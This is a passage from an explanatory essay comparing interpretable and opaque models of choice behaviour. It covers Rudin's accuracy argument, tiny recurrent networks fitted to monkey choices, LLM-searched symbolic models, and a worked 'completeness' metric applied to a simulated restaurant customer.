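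Readable theories may also have an advantage in unfamiliar situations. Liang describes a comparison in which opaque models predicted risky choices better than economic theories within one data set, but worse when trained on one set and tested on another. The theories did better mainly when the new set contained different lotteries.

This seems to conflict with the common complaint that rule-based agents fail outside the situations their designers planned for. But prospect theory is a formula that applies to any lottery, whereas John's dialogue table is a list. If the waiter offers soup and it isn't on the list, a formula for how much John would enjoy various foods would still give an answer.

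### Readable models that match opaque ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and readability. She writes that readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones if the data consist of meaningful variables. For example, using criminal records from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. Rudin also argues that when many different models fit a data set about equally well, at least one is likely to be readable.

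Most of her evidence comes from tables of this kind, which already contain meaningful variables such as the number of previous offences. A customer's remark to a waiter doesn't come with such variables. Even if a readable model exists, it can be hard to find. Converting some accurate models into readable ones of similar accuracy is computationally intractable.

Very small neural networks provide evidence closer to social behaviour, because they predict a series of choices by one individual. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used recurrent networks, which carry numbers from one choice to the next as a kind of memory, often only one to four in this study. In one task, monkeys chose between two options, one of which was rewarded more often until the odds reversed without warning. A network with two numbers predicted the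 monkeys' choices better than any classical theory the researchers tried.

Because the network's memory consisted of two numbers, the researchers could plot it as a point on a map. For each possible outcome, they drew arrows showing where the point would move next, and could read the monkey's strategy from the arrows. They found one new pattern, in which the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option. Suppose the left option has a value of 0.2 for the monkey and the right option 0.8, and the monkey chooses left and gets nothing. In a conventional model with a learning rate of 0.2, the value of left would fall towards zero, to 0.16. In the network, drift at the same rate would raise it to 0.32. When the researchers added this rule to a classical model, it predicted almost as well as the network.

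The networks with one or two numbers in memory had 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with two to ten for the classical models, and they needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from each animal before they predicted better than those models. The researchers reduced the number of choices needed by first training a large network on many individuals and then training the small one to imitate it. For one mouse, 350 choices were then enough.

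The best networks were also larger for richer tasks, carrying 5 to 20 numbers when people chose among three or more options. That is too many to plot in two dimensions, so the researchers summarised the networks' behaviour with regressions. Networks with two to four numbers still beat classical models of the same size. Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the gains as numerically modest and acknowledge that the approach may be hard to scale to more complex tasks.

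Another approach is to search for readable programs directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues had a language model write short programs that predict choices. Their system scored the programs on recorded behaviour, kept the best and prompted the language model to improve them. The resulting programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies in simple reward tasks better than established hand-written models.

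These results fill the gap in the argument, at least for simple tasks. People had failed to write the better rules but could read them once a machine had found them. A program found by search can still become too complicated to follow, so anyone who wants a readable one has to limit its length as well as reward its accuracy.

### From gambles to conversation

Almost all this evidence comes from tasks with a handful of options and a short, fixed description of each problem, and a conversation has neither. The lookup table also stops working for conversations, because two customers almost never say exactly the same thing after the same conversation, so nearly every row would contain a single answer.

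A researcher can still measure completeness for part of a conversation by sorting replies into categories. Of the 100 disappointed customers in the earlier example, 60 ordered something else, 30 left and 10 argued. Suppose a hand-built John does these things with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If we score predictions by −ln p, as in the Centaur study, guessing equally among the three has an average error of 1.099, John's is 0.921 and the best achievable is 0.898. His completeness is

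(1.099 − 0.921) / (1.099 − 0.898) ≈ 88%

An agent that always orders something else would have an infinite error, because it assigns zero probability to what 40 of the customers did.

But John's 88% doesn't measure his wording. He could reach it while repeating the same three sentences every evening, which a regular at the restaurant would soon notice. More detailed categories would capture more of his wording, but each new one needs more data, and they still wouldn't cover every possible sentence.

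Researchers could instead use a flexible model to approximate the best possible prediction, an approach Liang describes for data in which situations rarely repeat. For conversation, the obvious choice is a language model. A theory's measured completeness would then depend on how good that model is. If the theory has an error of 0.30, the naive guess 0.50 and the language model 0.25, the theory appears to be 80% complete. If a better language model later reaches 0.20, the same theory drops to 67%.

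The loss from using readable rules is probably larger in conversation than in choices between gambles. In the Woebot trial, users confirmed summaries from fixed categories 29 percentage points less often than generated ones, compared with a gap of 3.4 points in Peterson and colleagues' experiment. The two figures measure different things, and paraphrasing may explain part of the larger gap. Still, the scripted Woebot lost accuracy when it had to reduce an open sentence to one of a few labels, which no model of gambles has to do.

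Some researchers have begun to add language to choice tasks. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies choices between gambles described in words. In one of its methods, a language model extracts features inspired by BEAST from each description, and a regression uses them to predict the choice. An auditor could examine how the regression weights the features, but would have to test separately whether the language model had extracted them correctly.

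A social agent could be split the same way. The readable models are good candidates for deciding whether John leaves, since that is a choice among a few options. They are much less useful for interpreting what the waiter said or wording John's reply.
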